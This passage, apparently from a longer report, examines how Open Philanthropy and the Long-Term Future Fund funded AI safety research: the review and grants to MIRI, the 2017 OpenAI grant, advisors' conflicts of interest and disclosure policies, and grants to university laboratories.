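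Along with the forecasts, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research.

A donor might start out thinking that MIRI's research has a 50% chance of being valuable. If the donor accepts MIRI's claim, they might expect lukewarm reviews 80% of the time when research is valuable and 90% of the time when it is worthless. Lukewarm reviews should then lower the donor's estimate only slightly, from 50% to 47%. A donor with more faith in reviewers might expect valuable research to get lukewarm reviews only 40% of the time. If this donor keeps the 90% figure for worthless research, their estimate should fall to 31%.

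Neither the reviews nor the accuracy of the forecasts can show which donor is right. Soares said he expected reviews much like those MIRI had already received from a major AI conference. Anyone who had read those earlier reviews could have made a similar forecast, whether the reviewers had missed the point or had correctly judged that the work had little value.

If the value was real but hard to see, people who studied the work for longer should have come to appreciate it more. Christiano's relative optimism fits this, although people are also more likely to spend years on a question they already find promising. Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours, which is evidence against it. Soares later took some of the blame, because he had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failures the research would prevent instead of explaining early on that most of it wasn't meant to prevent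 specific failures. When Dewey wrote up his understanding partway through, Soares found many misunderstandings.

The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Soares had considered the two companion papers a single result. Open Philanthropy also left out a paper he had suggested, on how agents that predict one another can each treat the other's true strategy as a real possibility. He had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review.

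### Why good ideas might look unimpressive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a different reason to expect good work to get poor reviews. He argued in an email, parts of which Open Philanthropy saw before the review, that progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant becoming clearer about the problems.

Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to hold it. Later they realize that nobody knows how to design a system that is indifferent to whether someone switches it off. Next they find a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and much later a practical one. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such indifference had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still thought it was a lot of progress, because anyone who had read it would know that there was an unsolved problem and where to start.

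He saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused about a subject. He thought the core of a technique that someone could eventually use in a safe AI would probably take up three paragraphs. Reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with it themselves.

If Yudkowsky was right, asking how hard a result was to get would systematically undervalue the best conceptual work. Open Philanthropy's form asked outside reviewers to measure difficulty in labor, such as whether a graduate student could make similar progress in a month, but a student can reproduce a simple idea in an afternoon once someone else has had it. The theorem-proving paper won praise partly for requiring a rare combination of skills, which Yudkowsky's standard would not count in its favor.

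But useless ideas can look simple too, so while the argument is a reason not to hold simplicity against an idea, it is not a reason to count it in the idea's favor. Reviewers could also have recognized an idea as both simple and important, because the form had a separate question about significance. Much of the criticism had nothing to do with simplicity. Reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence", for example, objected to gaps in a proof and to a setup so general that it allowed only weak conclusions.

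### Dewey's argument and the replies

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design, warning that some of it would probably turn out to be wrong. He began with the best case he could make for the research. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and at some point people may lose the ability to intervene. Designers without a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning properly before they build such a system. Dewey accepted much of this argument but doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would provide that understanding.

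Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real one. The best-developed description of this kind was Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that the theory had inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. Neural networks might also work so differently from the theory that using it to describe them would not help.

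Dewey also thought that a promising theory should have attracted more supporters among AI researchers. Because of these doubts, he gave a mature version of the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming that little other alignment research took place. He halved that figure because he thought it would be better to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If the training worked, the system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse.

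Soares replied that MIRI wanted tools like probability theory, which engineers use to analyze systems that follow it only approximately. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor at the time but was still causing security flaws decades later. Another reader pointed out that when several processes in a program share data, programmers use formal logic to specify how the processes should take turns, without trying to describe the whole program. These replies weaken the objection that complete descriptions have not been useful, though they do not show that MIRI's theories would be useful in the same way.

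Another reply was that the alternative looked better mainly because fewer people had looked for faults in it. The alternative was largely Christiano's proposal, and he accepted the basic point. But he added that his approach was concrete enough to write code for, which made it easier to criticize, and that MIRI would eventually face several of the same problems.

Dewey himself gave the best evidence that experts can overlook good conceptual work. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, mainly because a few philosophers who had examined it closely thought so. Yet it had won few supporters among professional philosophers, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He doubted that the same explanation applied to highly reliable agent design, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and AI researchers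 had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, including corrigibility and specifying human values.

Open Philanthropy's advisors had consistently found those other topics more promising too. Much of the work on those topics was conceptual, so the advisors' low opinion of agent foundations cannot have come from a general dislike of conceptual work. It may still have reflected a preference for topics that lead to experiments, as corrigibility soon did.

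Soares traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning a powerful AI system that nobody understood in principle, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. In the decade since the review, AI has progressed mainly through deep learning. That makes agent foundations harder to apply, as the advisors expected, but it does not settle how dangerous it is to build such systems without a theory of how they reason.

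Dewey's final estimate of 10% is less damning than it sounds. One reader argued that if a research program had a 10% chance of being essential to avoiding catastrophe, everyone available should work on it. Dewey saw two reasons to make an additional grant: few other funders would step in, and MIRI could use more money immediately. But this research did less to build the field than other safety work, because so few AI researchers cared for it. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence and to give researchers a chance to become interested, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

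### The later grants

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI a much larger grant in October 2017, of $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had rejected in 2016. The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who, according to Open Philanthropy, was interested in safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's research. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made more grants in the area by then.

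Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, though its advisors were still skeptical on balance. It said it would not usually make such a large grant because of one review, but this review added to the reasons it had given in 2016.

Open Philanthropy had been unsure whether any first-rate outsider would see value in MIRI's work, and one enthusiastic reviewer was enough to show that somebody did, even though a single such reviewer can be a poor guide, as Wang found with rejected machine learning papers. In the example of the donor who trusts MIRI's claim, valuable research gets a glowing review 20% of the time and worthless research 10% of the time, so a glowing review raises the donor's estimated chance that the research is valuable from 50% to 67%.

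That calculation assumes Open Philanthropy asked only one reviewer. If worthless research has a 10% chance of exciting any given reviewer, and a funder asks ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had consulted about logical induction.

After Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, a critic of MIRI bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next assessment would be no more favorable. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

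Open Philanthropy wanted to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), whether Open Philanthropy might give more depended partly on MIRI raising enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

From 2019, a committee set the size of the grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from the grantees, discussed it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If three members wanted to give an organization $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would receive $3 million, even though two of the three wanted to give less. A member who strongly believed in an organization could therefore raise its grant without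 persuading the others.

| Award | General support | Period | How Open Philanthropy decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff, after the review of five papers and results |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff, after the strong review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of the committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of the committee's votes |

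The committee decided 71% of the $14.6 million total. The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it did not mention any new technical review. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives the same explanation for the largest grant.

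Open Philanthropy made the $500,000 grant after twelve reviewers' work and 100 hours of study. The committee's grants were about 20 times as large in total, but they relied on the judgment of a few people who knew the organizations. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not providing as much oversight as it would like, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It discontinued the committee in February 2022.

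Open Philanthropy also exceeded its earlier target with the 2020 grant. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, the grant provided $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) estimated was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund added $100,000. Open Philanthropy had planned for $1.46 million of its grant to come from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, but it dropped that partnership and other funders supplied the money.

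Open Philanthropy also made two smaller grants: $150,000 for a program that retrained people for AI safety work, and $100,000, through MIRI, for the forecasting project AI Impacts.

### Research that outsiders could not review

By the time of the later grants, much of MIRI's technical research was no longer public. Buck Shlegeris, who managed the retraining program, wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that most of his own work there was part of research that was "nondisclosed-by-default". It involved thinking about mathematics and writing related software, and he could not answer many questions about it.

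Outsiders could not have repeated the 2016 review on MIRI's unpublished work, nor could they have counted papers from it. A funder that rewarded countable output would therefore have cut MIRI's grant, but Open Philanthropy increased it. Some conceptual work stayed public. One researcher whom MIRI funded wrote that the nondisclosure policy had not affected him directly and that he published the vast majority of his work.

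The grants were for general support, so MIRI could choose how to divide the money among agent foundations, its newer research, workshops and training. The $14.6 million is therefore an upper limit on what these grants paid for agent foundations, and the amount could be much lower.

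## Technical advisors and the disclosure of conflicts of interest

The four AI researchers who read MIRI's papers in 2016 also advised Open Philanthropy on other decisions. Amodei sat on the review panel for the 2015 competition, and he and Christiano both worked at OpenAI by the time Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. The advisors understood the research better than the staff who relied on them, but some had ties to the organizations asking for money.

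### Why Open Philanthropy needed advisors

Open Philanthropy's leaders were generalists who compared causes as different as farm animal welfare and pandemics. In a 2016 essay for the organization, Karnofsky defended "hits-based giving," which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. He thought this required a deep understanding of each subject, which a funder could get through a great deal of work or a trusting relationship with someone who already had it.

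Open Philanthropy relied heavily on Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei for advice on AI. All four were early in their careers. When they published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two colleagues in June 2016, Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, and Steinhardt and Christiano were doctoral students. Many professors had longer track records in AI, but few had spent much time on the risks from advanced systems.

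The advisors judged proposals and papers and helped Open Philanthropy decide which AI companies and laboratories mattered most. They also passed on what other researchers were saying. During the 2015 competition, for example, they reported that some applicants were confused about overhead costs and worried about who was on the review panel.

### Amodei's influence on the 2015 awards

Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round of the 2015 competition, and ten did. The panel funded four of the ten and rejected four. Open Philanthropy's notes did not show whether the panel rejected the other two or the applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without his support. If so, four of the 37 awards depended on his support, together worth about $770,000 if they were of average size.

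Open Philanthropy took the four awards as a sign that Amodei's presence on the panel had helped, because the proposals had passed another round of review. But he could have argued for them again in that round, so it was not an independent test of his judgment. The results of the four projects would be better evidence, and Open Philanthropy said it had no confident view of their likely impact.

It did not name the projects either, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei favored experiments. There is a hint in GiveWell's August 2015 account of the competition, which listed some research directions that Open Philanthropy found particularly promising, though with low confidence. They included making AI systems' reasoning transparent and helping systems cope with unfamiliar situations and judge their own certainty accurately. Researchers could test all three on existing systems. GiveWell did not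 attribute the list to Amodei, but unfamiliar situations were also one of the five problems that he and his colleagues described ten months later.

Even if all four projects were experiments, they made up only about a tenth of the awards, too few to explain the whole portfolio. But this count excludes any proposals that Amodei helped to defeat.

### A shared taste in research

"Concrete Problems" had six authors, four of whom were advising the field's largest funder the year the paper came out. It argued for empirical work on modern machine learning, and that summer the same four people were judging MIRI's much more theoretical agenda.

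When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it wrote that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge work on AI capabilities, an intuition it attributed partly to its advisors. It had a reservation about the grant because MIRI lacked hands-on experience with machine learning.

This is evidence that the advisors shared a taste in research, and there is no sign of misconduct. They had published their views, and anyone qualified to review the work would have had views too. A panel of logicians might have had the opposite preference. The four also disagreed about MIRI, with Christiano more hopeful than the rest.

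Four reviewers' opinions are less informative than they seem when the reviewers share a taste. In the earlier model of noisy evaluation, averaging the scores of four independent reviewers raised the share of conceptual proposals that passed from about 2% to about 10%. If half of the variance in each reviewer's error comes from assumptions all four share, averaging reduces only the other half. The variance of the combined error is then 18 + 18/4 = 22.5, compared with 9 for independent reviewers, and about 5% of conceptual proposals pass. Adding more reviewers with the same background would never raise the figure much above 6%. A funder in this position would gain more from one well-informed reviewer with different assumptions.

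### How Open Philanthropy handled ties before 2017

GiveWell's 2015 account lists many relationships between Open Philanthropy's staff and people involved in the competition. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell analyst. Two more came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Nick Beckstead was a trustee. Beckstead took part in decisions about the grant and also had ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with which five applicants were associated.

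One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell did not name this person, so readers could not check whether the proposal had won. (Christiano led one of the winning projects, on how machines might learn what people value.)

In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy tried to avoid a conflict of interest rather than only disclose it. It chose newer MIRI papers partly because Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped write some of the older ones. This kept him from reviewing his own work, but loyalty or disagreement left over from working with MIRI could still have affected his judgment. His opinion was still useful because he knew the subject.

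In its April 2017 assessment of the competition, Open Philanthropy disclosed another tie. It praised Steinhardt's workshop as good for field-building and noted in brackets that he was one of its technical advisors. A larger weakness, which Open Philanthropy also disclosed, was that much of the assessment relied on the opinions of Dewey and Lempel, who had both worked on the competition and were partly judging their own work.

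### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The annual payment of $10 million was nearly as large as the $10.5 million the Centre for Effective Altruism had forecast for the entire field's spending that year. The total was 60 times what MIRI had received the previous August.

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

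Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, though it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. It wanted to be closely involved with a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Such a laboratory could give people a place to do safety research and make the subject more respectable. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

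Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It thought close contact with OpenAI would help it respond to many possible situations, and considered this more useful than backing any particular line of research. The grant is difficult to classify, both for this reason and because it supported a whole laboratory, most of whose work aimed to make AI more capable. Counting the $30 million as funding for accident-style problems would add a single entry about twice as large as all of MIRI's general support from Open Philanthropy through 2020.

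Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the end of the grant page. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also relied in large part on its technical advisors when it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories that best fit its description, so two of the four advisors worked for an organization that their advice had helped it choose. Open Philanthropy said it had also consulted other safety organizations and AI laboratories, but did not mention anyone stepping aside from the decision.

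The ties matter more for the parts of the argument that depended on assessing people, because friendship or family ties are most likely to distort that kind of assessment. Those parts were whether OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values and whether a board seat would make the laboratory safer. Both were harder for outsiders to judge than whether OpenAI was a leading laboratory, which they could check and which the next decade confirmed.

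### Objections to the grant

In April 2017, former GiveWell analyst Ben Hoffman criticized Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He pointed out that the grant was only about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment, and inferred that OpenAI wanted something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He feared that a year later, people deciding where to give would see the same funder supporting both OpenAI and safety groups such as MIRI, and would conclude that the safety community approved of OpenAI.

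Readers suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free but named a price to make refusing others easier. Its backers had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million in cash could have been a larger share of its available money than Hoffman assumed. Hoffman replied that the grant was a mistake in either case. If the money mattered to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organization that he thought increased the risk. If it didn't, Open Philanthropy had mainly provided its endorsement.

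The first half of this reply assumes that OpenAI's growth was harmful, which Open Philanthropy did not believe. The second half requires comparing the harm from the endorsement with the value of Karnofsky's influence, which is hard to estimate even in hindsight. A participant in a later online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, described OpenAI's offer as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy could easily have declined. This supports Hoffman's view that OpenAI didn't badly need the money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was seeking an endorsement. The discussion also included the point that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member made.

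Hoffman's post did not mention the household or the engagement. Those ties attracted more attention later, as the people involved changed roles. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, who by then was married to Daniela, the company's president.

### The case against strict rules

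A year before the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky had defended close ties in his essay on hits-based giving. He conceded that they created a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity. But he argued that if a few projects account for most of a funder's impact, excluding the people who understand those projects best could greatly reduce that impact. He himself lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and a rule that his friends could neither advise him nor seek grants would have deprived him of some of the opinions he valued most.

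He listed five safeguards. Staff should tell decision-makers about relevant ties, actively seek opposing views, learn the most important issues for themselves, ask how a relationship might be distorting their perception, and consult colleagues without ties. Two of these were hard to apply in AI. Open Philanthropy used advisors because its staff could not easily master the issues, and colleagues without ties were often those who knew least about the subject.

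In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publicly disclosing personal relationships with grantees. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff who investigated grants still had to report their ties internally before anyone approved a grant.

Open Philanthropy also removed most of its earlier disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. The remaining disclosures are therefore a poor guide to how common such ties were. The change also came before MIRI's three largest grants, so a missing disclosure on those grant pages doesn't mean there was no tie.

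### A co-founder's grant in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund faced the same problem with much smaller sums. Its report *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, including $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan to do deconfusion research. He hoped to develop a way to prove what a particular AI system could and could not represent. AlphaGo, for example, can represent patterns on a Go board but not a plan to seize power. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended the grant, wrote that he and Srinivasan had founded a software company together and that Srinivasan had been its chief technology officer.

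Zhu said he recommended the grant because he found the research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he and Srinivasan talked. He gave the same reasons for two other grantees in that round, and he disclosed no business tie to either. This suggests he did not hold his former co-founder to a lower standard, though the standard depended heavily on his own impressions. MIRI researchers were to assess the quality of the work for all three grants.

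In this case, funding for conceptual work involved a personal tie, whereas Open Philanthropy's advisors leaned toward machine learning. Relying on a personal network can favor either kind of research, depending on what its members value.

### The fund's draft policy

In February 2020, a member of the Long-Term Future Fund published a draft, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, for comment. It added to a more general draft policy at the Centre for Effective Altruism that barred fund members from deciding on grants to their own organizations.

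| Fund member's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic relationship now or within the past year | Recusal (taking no part in the vote) |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the member votes |
| Shared home | Public disclosure if the member votes |
| Close friendship, such as about four hours together each month | Disclosure |
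| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

These rules would have required Zhu to disclose his tie to Srinivasan, which he had already done, but would still have allowed him to vote. The same would probably have applied to Karnofsky, who shared a home with two OpenAI researchers.

Some readers found the draft too lax. One thought close friends and active collaborators should always recuse themselves. Another argued that recusal has little downside, because the other members can still vote and the recused member can still tell them about the applicant.

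The fund member who wrote the draft disagreed. For most grants, only one or two members knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to have ties to the applicants. The whole fund could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant. In the drafter's experience, when members recused themselves, nobody else argued for the project, so good applications failed. Strict recusal would also penalize applicants for getting to know the people who fund their field. The drafter preferred to disclose a lot at first and let donors say whether the resulting grants looked biased.

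### Whether disclosure corrects a bias

Disclosure can correct a decision only if the decision-makers know how much to adjust. In the earlier model, a stranger's score for a conceptual proposal is so noisy that k is only 0.2. Suppose a friend of the applicant understands the work better, which halves the typical error and raises k to 0.5, but also adds two points out of friendship. The table shows how a funder should interpret a score of 12 from each (the model's scale has no upper limit).

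| Source of the score | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Stranger | 6.4 |
| Friend, with the tie hidden | 8.5 |
| Friend, with the tie disclosed and known to add two points | 7.5 |
| Friend, with the tie disclosed but its effect uncertain (two points on average, with a standard deviation of three) | 6.7 |

With a bar of 7.7, the funder would make the grant only if the friendship stayed hidden, so disclosure prevents a mistake. Disclosure also lets the funder keep the useful information in the friend's score. If that score were 13, the corrected estimate would be 8.0, which clears the bar. A 13 from a stranger would give an estimate of only 6.6, so a rule that always excluded friends would reject the project. But much of this advantage disappears when nobody knows how strongly friendship affects the score, and the funders published no figures that could be used to estimate the effect.

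Colleagues who are told of a conflict of interest can discount a vote before the money goes out, while donors usually learn of it afterwards, when they can only decide whether to keep trusting the fund. One reader of the draft compared the Long-Term Future Fund to a public company, whose many shareholders depend on published information. The same reader compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, whose few owners can ask for the details. This is a good reason for the fund to publish more than Open Philanthropy did, but the public still had an interest in Open Philanthropy's conflicts because its decisions affected the whole field.

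### Whether a small field can supply independent reviewers

The 2016 MIRI review suggests that independent reviewers could check the mathematics, but that few people without ties had thought enough about advanced AI to judge whether the research would reduce the risk.

Even the people who argued over the OpenAI grant knew one another. GiveWell's 2015 disclosures record that Hoffman shared a house with Soares, the head of MIRI. The reader who challenged Hoffman most persistently began by disclosing that they were friends with the person who was the strongest link between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy.

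Funders also had limited time. Dewey could spend 100 hours on MIRI because Open Philanthropy was considering a $3 million grant, but the same effort would have made little sense for Srinivasan's $30,000 grant. A small fund can more easily get a second opinion from someone outside its circle, and the Long-Term Future Fund did look for additional references when a grant's only strong supporters had ties to the applicant.

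Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, later adopted a more formal procedure. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, an undated online post, criticized it for publishing its disclosure policy but not its full conflict rules, even though large foundations such as Gates and Hewlett published theirs. By 2025, Open Philanthropy had put a summary of its rules online. Staff who investigate grants list their close relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides which conflicts require action. It may have the investigator tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the case.

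The choice depends partly on whether suitable alternative reviewers are available. This is practical, but protection against conflicts of interest may therefore be weakest in specialties with the fewest experts, such as agent foundations in 2016. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* continues the policy under the funder's new name and still acknowledges that many staff have close ties to organizations that benefit from the funder's grants.

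Since then, some of the most important potential conflicts have come from donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organizations expected to distribute a new wave of donations from AI fortunes. The other was the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The technology news site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' market value.

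Coefficient Giving's rules restrict its staff's investments and personal interests, but the published summary does not cover donors' financial interests. A reviewer with no friends at Anthropic could still hesitate to fund criticism of the company if future budgets depended on its shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical essay on effective altruism, predicts that Anthropic employees' shared networks and financial interests will make their giving similar enough to shape the field. The essay presents this prediction as testable and notes that government funding for AI safety is growing, which would give researchers money that does not depend on the same companies.

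## Open Philanthropy's grants to university researchers

Open Philanthropy relied most heavily on its staff and technical advisors when it funded universities, because it held no competition for most of these grants. Between 2016 and 2019 it committed about $13 million to six projects.

| Lead researchers | Award | Length | Initial subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (August 2016) | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Learning human values, including some conceptual questions |
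| Percy Liang, Stanford (May 2017) | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Reliable machine learning, and goals given in ordinary language |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Mila, Montreal (July 2017) | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Safety projects of their own choice |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley (October 2017) | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Robots whose stated objective differs from the intended one |
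| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley (November 2018) | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Robustness and interpretability |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley (December 2019) | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Robustness and learning what people value |

Projects led from Berkeley received 71% of the money. The last two awards (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*; Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*) went to people already close to the program. Abbeel and Dragan had helped launch Russell's center, and Steinhardt had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

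### Long terms and few conditions

These grants count against the claim that early safety funding was always short and tied to deliverables. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it would have considered the Mila grant worthwhile if Bengio had pursued exactly the projects he proposed, but it left him free to drop them for better ones and wanted his students to explore their own ideas. Levine and Dragan could also change their focus during the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). None of the published terms included a schedule of papers or software. Open Philanthropy planned to have in-depth talks with Liang roughly every six months, and with Bengio after six months and then once a year.

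The grants' terms resemble those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose scientists began to outperform their peers only after four or five years. But Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend only about a fifth of their time on the funded work. They faced the ordinary incentives of their field the rest of the time, and so did their students, who would need publications to find jobs.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, a conceptual group, was shorter than these grants to machine learning laboratories but similar in yearly value. It was worth $500,000 for one year, while the three grants of 2017 came to about $334,000 a year for Liang, $363,000 for Levine and Dragan, and $600,000 for the Montreal group. The difference in length narrowed in October 2017, when MIRI received three years of funding.

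### How staff chose the professors

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff set out to meet AI researchers they didn't already know well. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by May, when Karnofsky described the effort. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been very skeptical declined to talk. Similar outreach later led them to Bengio and several of his students.

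Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, called Open Philanthropy's grants to university researchers "relationship-based grants". He explained that the problems Open Philanthropy cared about were somewhat unusual and hard to communicate, so staff needed long conversations with professors and students to work out which projects would be most useful. A public call, by contrast, gives applicants only a few pages from which to guess what a funder wants.

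Open Philanthropy sometimes paid researchers for the time they spent discussing a possible grant. According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), Liang received a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017 so that he could take part properly in discussions about a larger one. He then described which problems he meant to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. This was a small example of a grant that pays a scientist to think about changing direction, which Myers had not found in medicine. The discussions should also have reduced relabeling, because it is harder to feign interest through months of questions than in one proposal.

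Two technical advisors reviewed Liang's proposal. Both were largely positive, though they disagreed with him and with each other about parts of it. MIRI had received a much more extensive review, even though its first grant was less than half the size of Liang's.

Liang's record explains much of the difference. As a Stanford professor of machine learning, he had already passed years of review by his field, and Open Philanthropy could rely on those judgments instead of commissioning new reviews. By doing so, it also adopted the field's standards, which favor results that experiments can confirm. It could therefore favor such work without rejecting any conceptual proposals.

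Open Philanthropy also gave less weight to doubts about established laboratories. Some advisors had reservations about Bengio's plan, but staff were "not especially concerned", because they expected researchers in a new field to disagree. Open Philanthropy had cut MIRI's grant to a third of the yearly sum under discussion, partly because of doubts about its research. The doubts about Bengio's plan were less serious, since the advisors thought some of his agenda quite likely to be valuable. His grant also had a justification that did not depend on his agenda. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies, so the money could pay off through them.

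The advisors' opinions would matter again at the end of the four years. Open Philanthropy expected to end its support for Bengio if he spent half or more of the money on research directions it did not find promising. For Liang, it planned to consider his results, his next steps and how well his group had prepared students to enter the field. A professor who hoped for renewal therefore had some reason to choose research the advisors would like, though much less than one who faced a review every year.

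### Whether the researchers brought their problems with them

Liang had an earlier grant of $255,160 from the Future of Life Institute for "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness", so the two grants can be compared directly. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, the earlier project was motivated by the complaint that existing methods concentrate on fitting the outputs in the training data, and it aimed to make AI depend on assumptions that people could test.

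In 2017 Liang listed four possible topics:

- resisting inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes
- verifying that machine learning software does what its designers specified
- building systems that know when they are uncertain
- letting people explain goals to a machine in ordinary language

The first and third clearly continue the earlier project. Liang thought researchers could make empirically verifiable progress on all four, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help against catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy noted that success against those risks would be much harder to evaluate.

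Researchers largely brought their own problems, which were already safety problems. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most but funded him anyway, partly because Dewey had once doubted a line of research and Liang had persuaded him it was likely to be useful.

Dewey saw a similar pattern at a workshop where Open Philanthropy asked grantees and potential grantees to give talks on alignment. The academics took to the subject quickly. He reported that their ideas were closely related to their earlier fields, but that they approached those fields from an angle closer to what he thought alignment might require. That is a modest change, and Dewey had helped choose many of the speakers he was assessing.

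Open Philanthropy used the same method to choose its grant to Russell's center, which could also pay for conceptual work. The possible topics listed in Open Philanthropy (2016) include the properties of an ideal system of values, trade-offs between people, and whether values remain stable over a long time. They also include how to give a machine goals that depend on words like "health" and "death", which designers can only partly define and machines can only partly observe. Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority that it knew of. It did not say how much of the $5.6 million would go to the conceptual questions.

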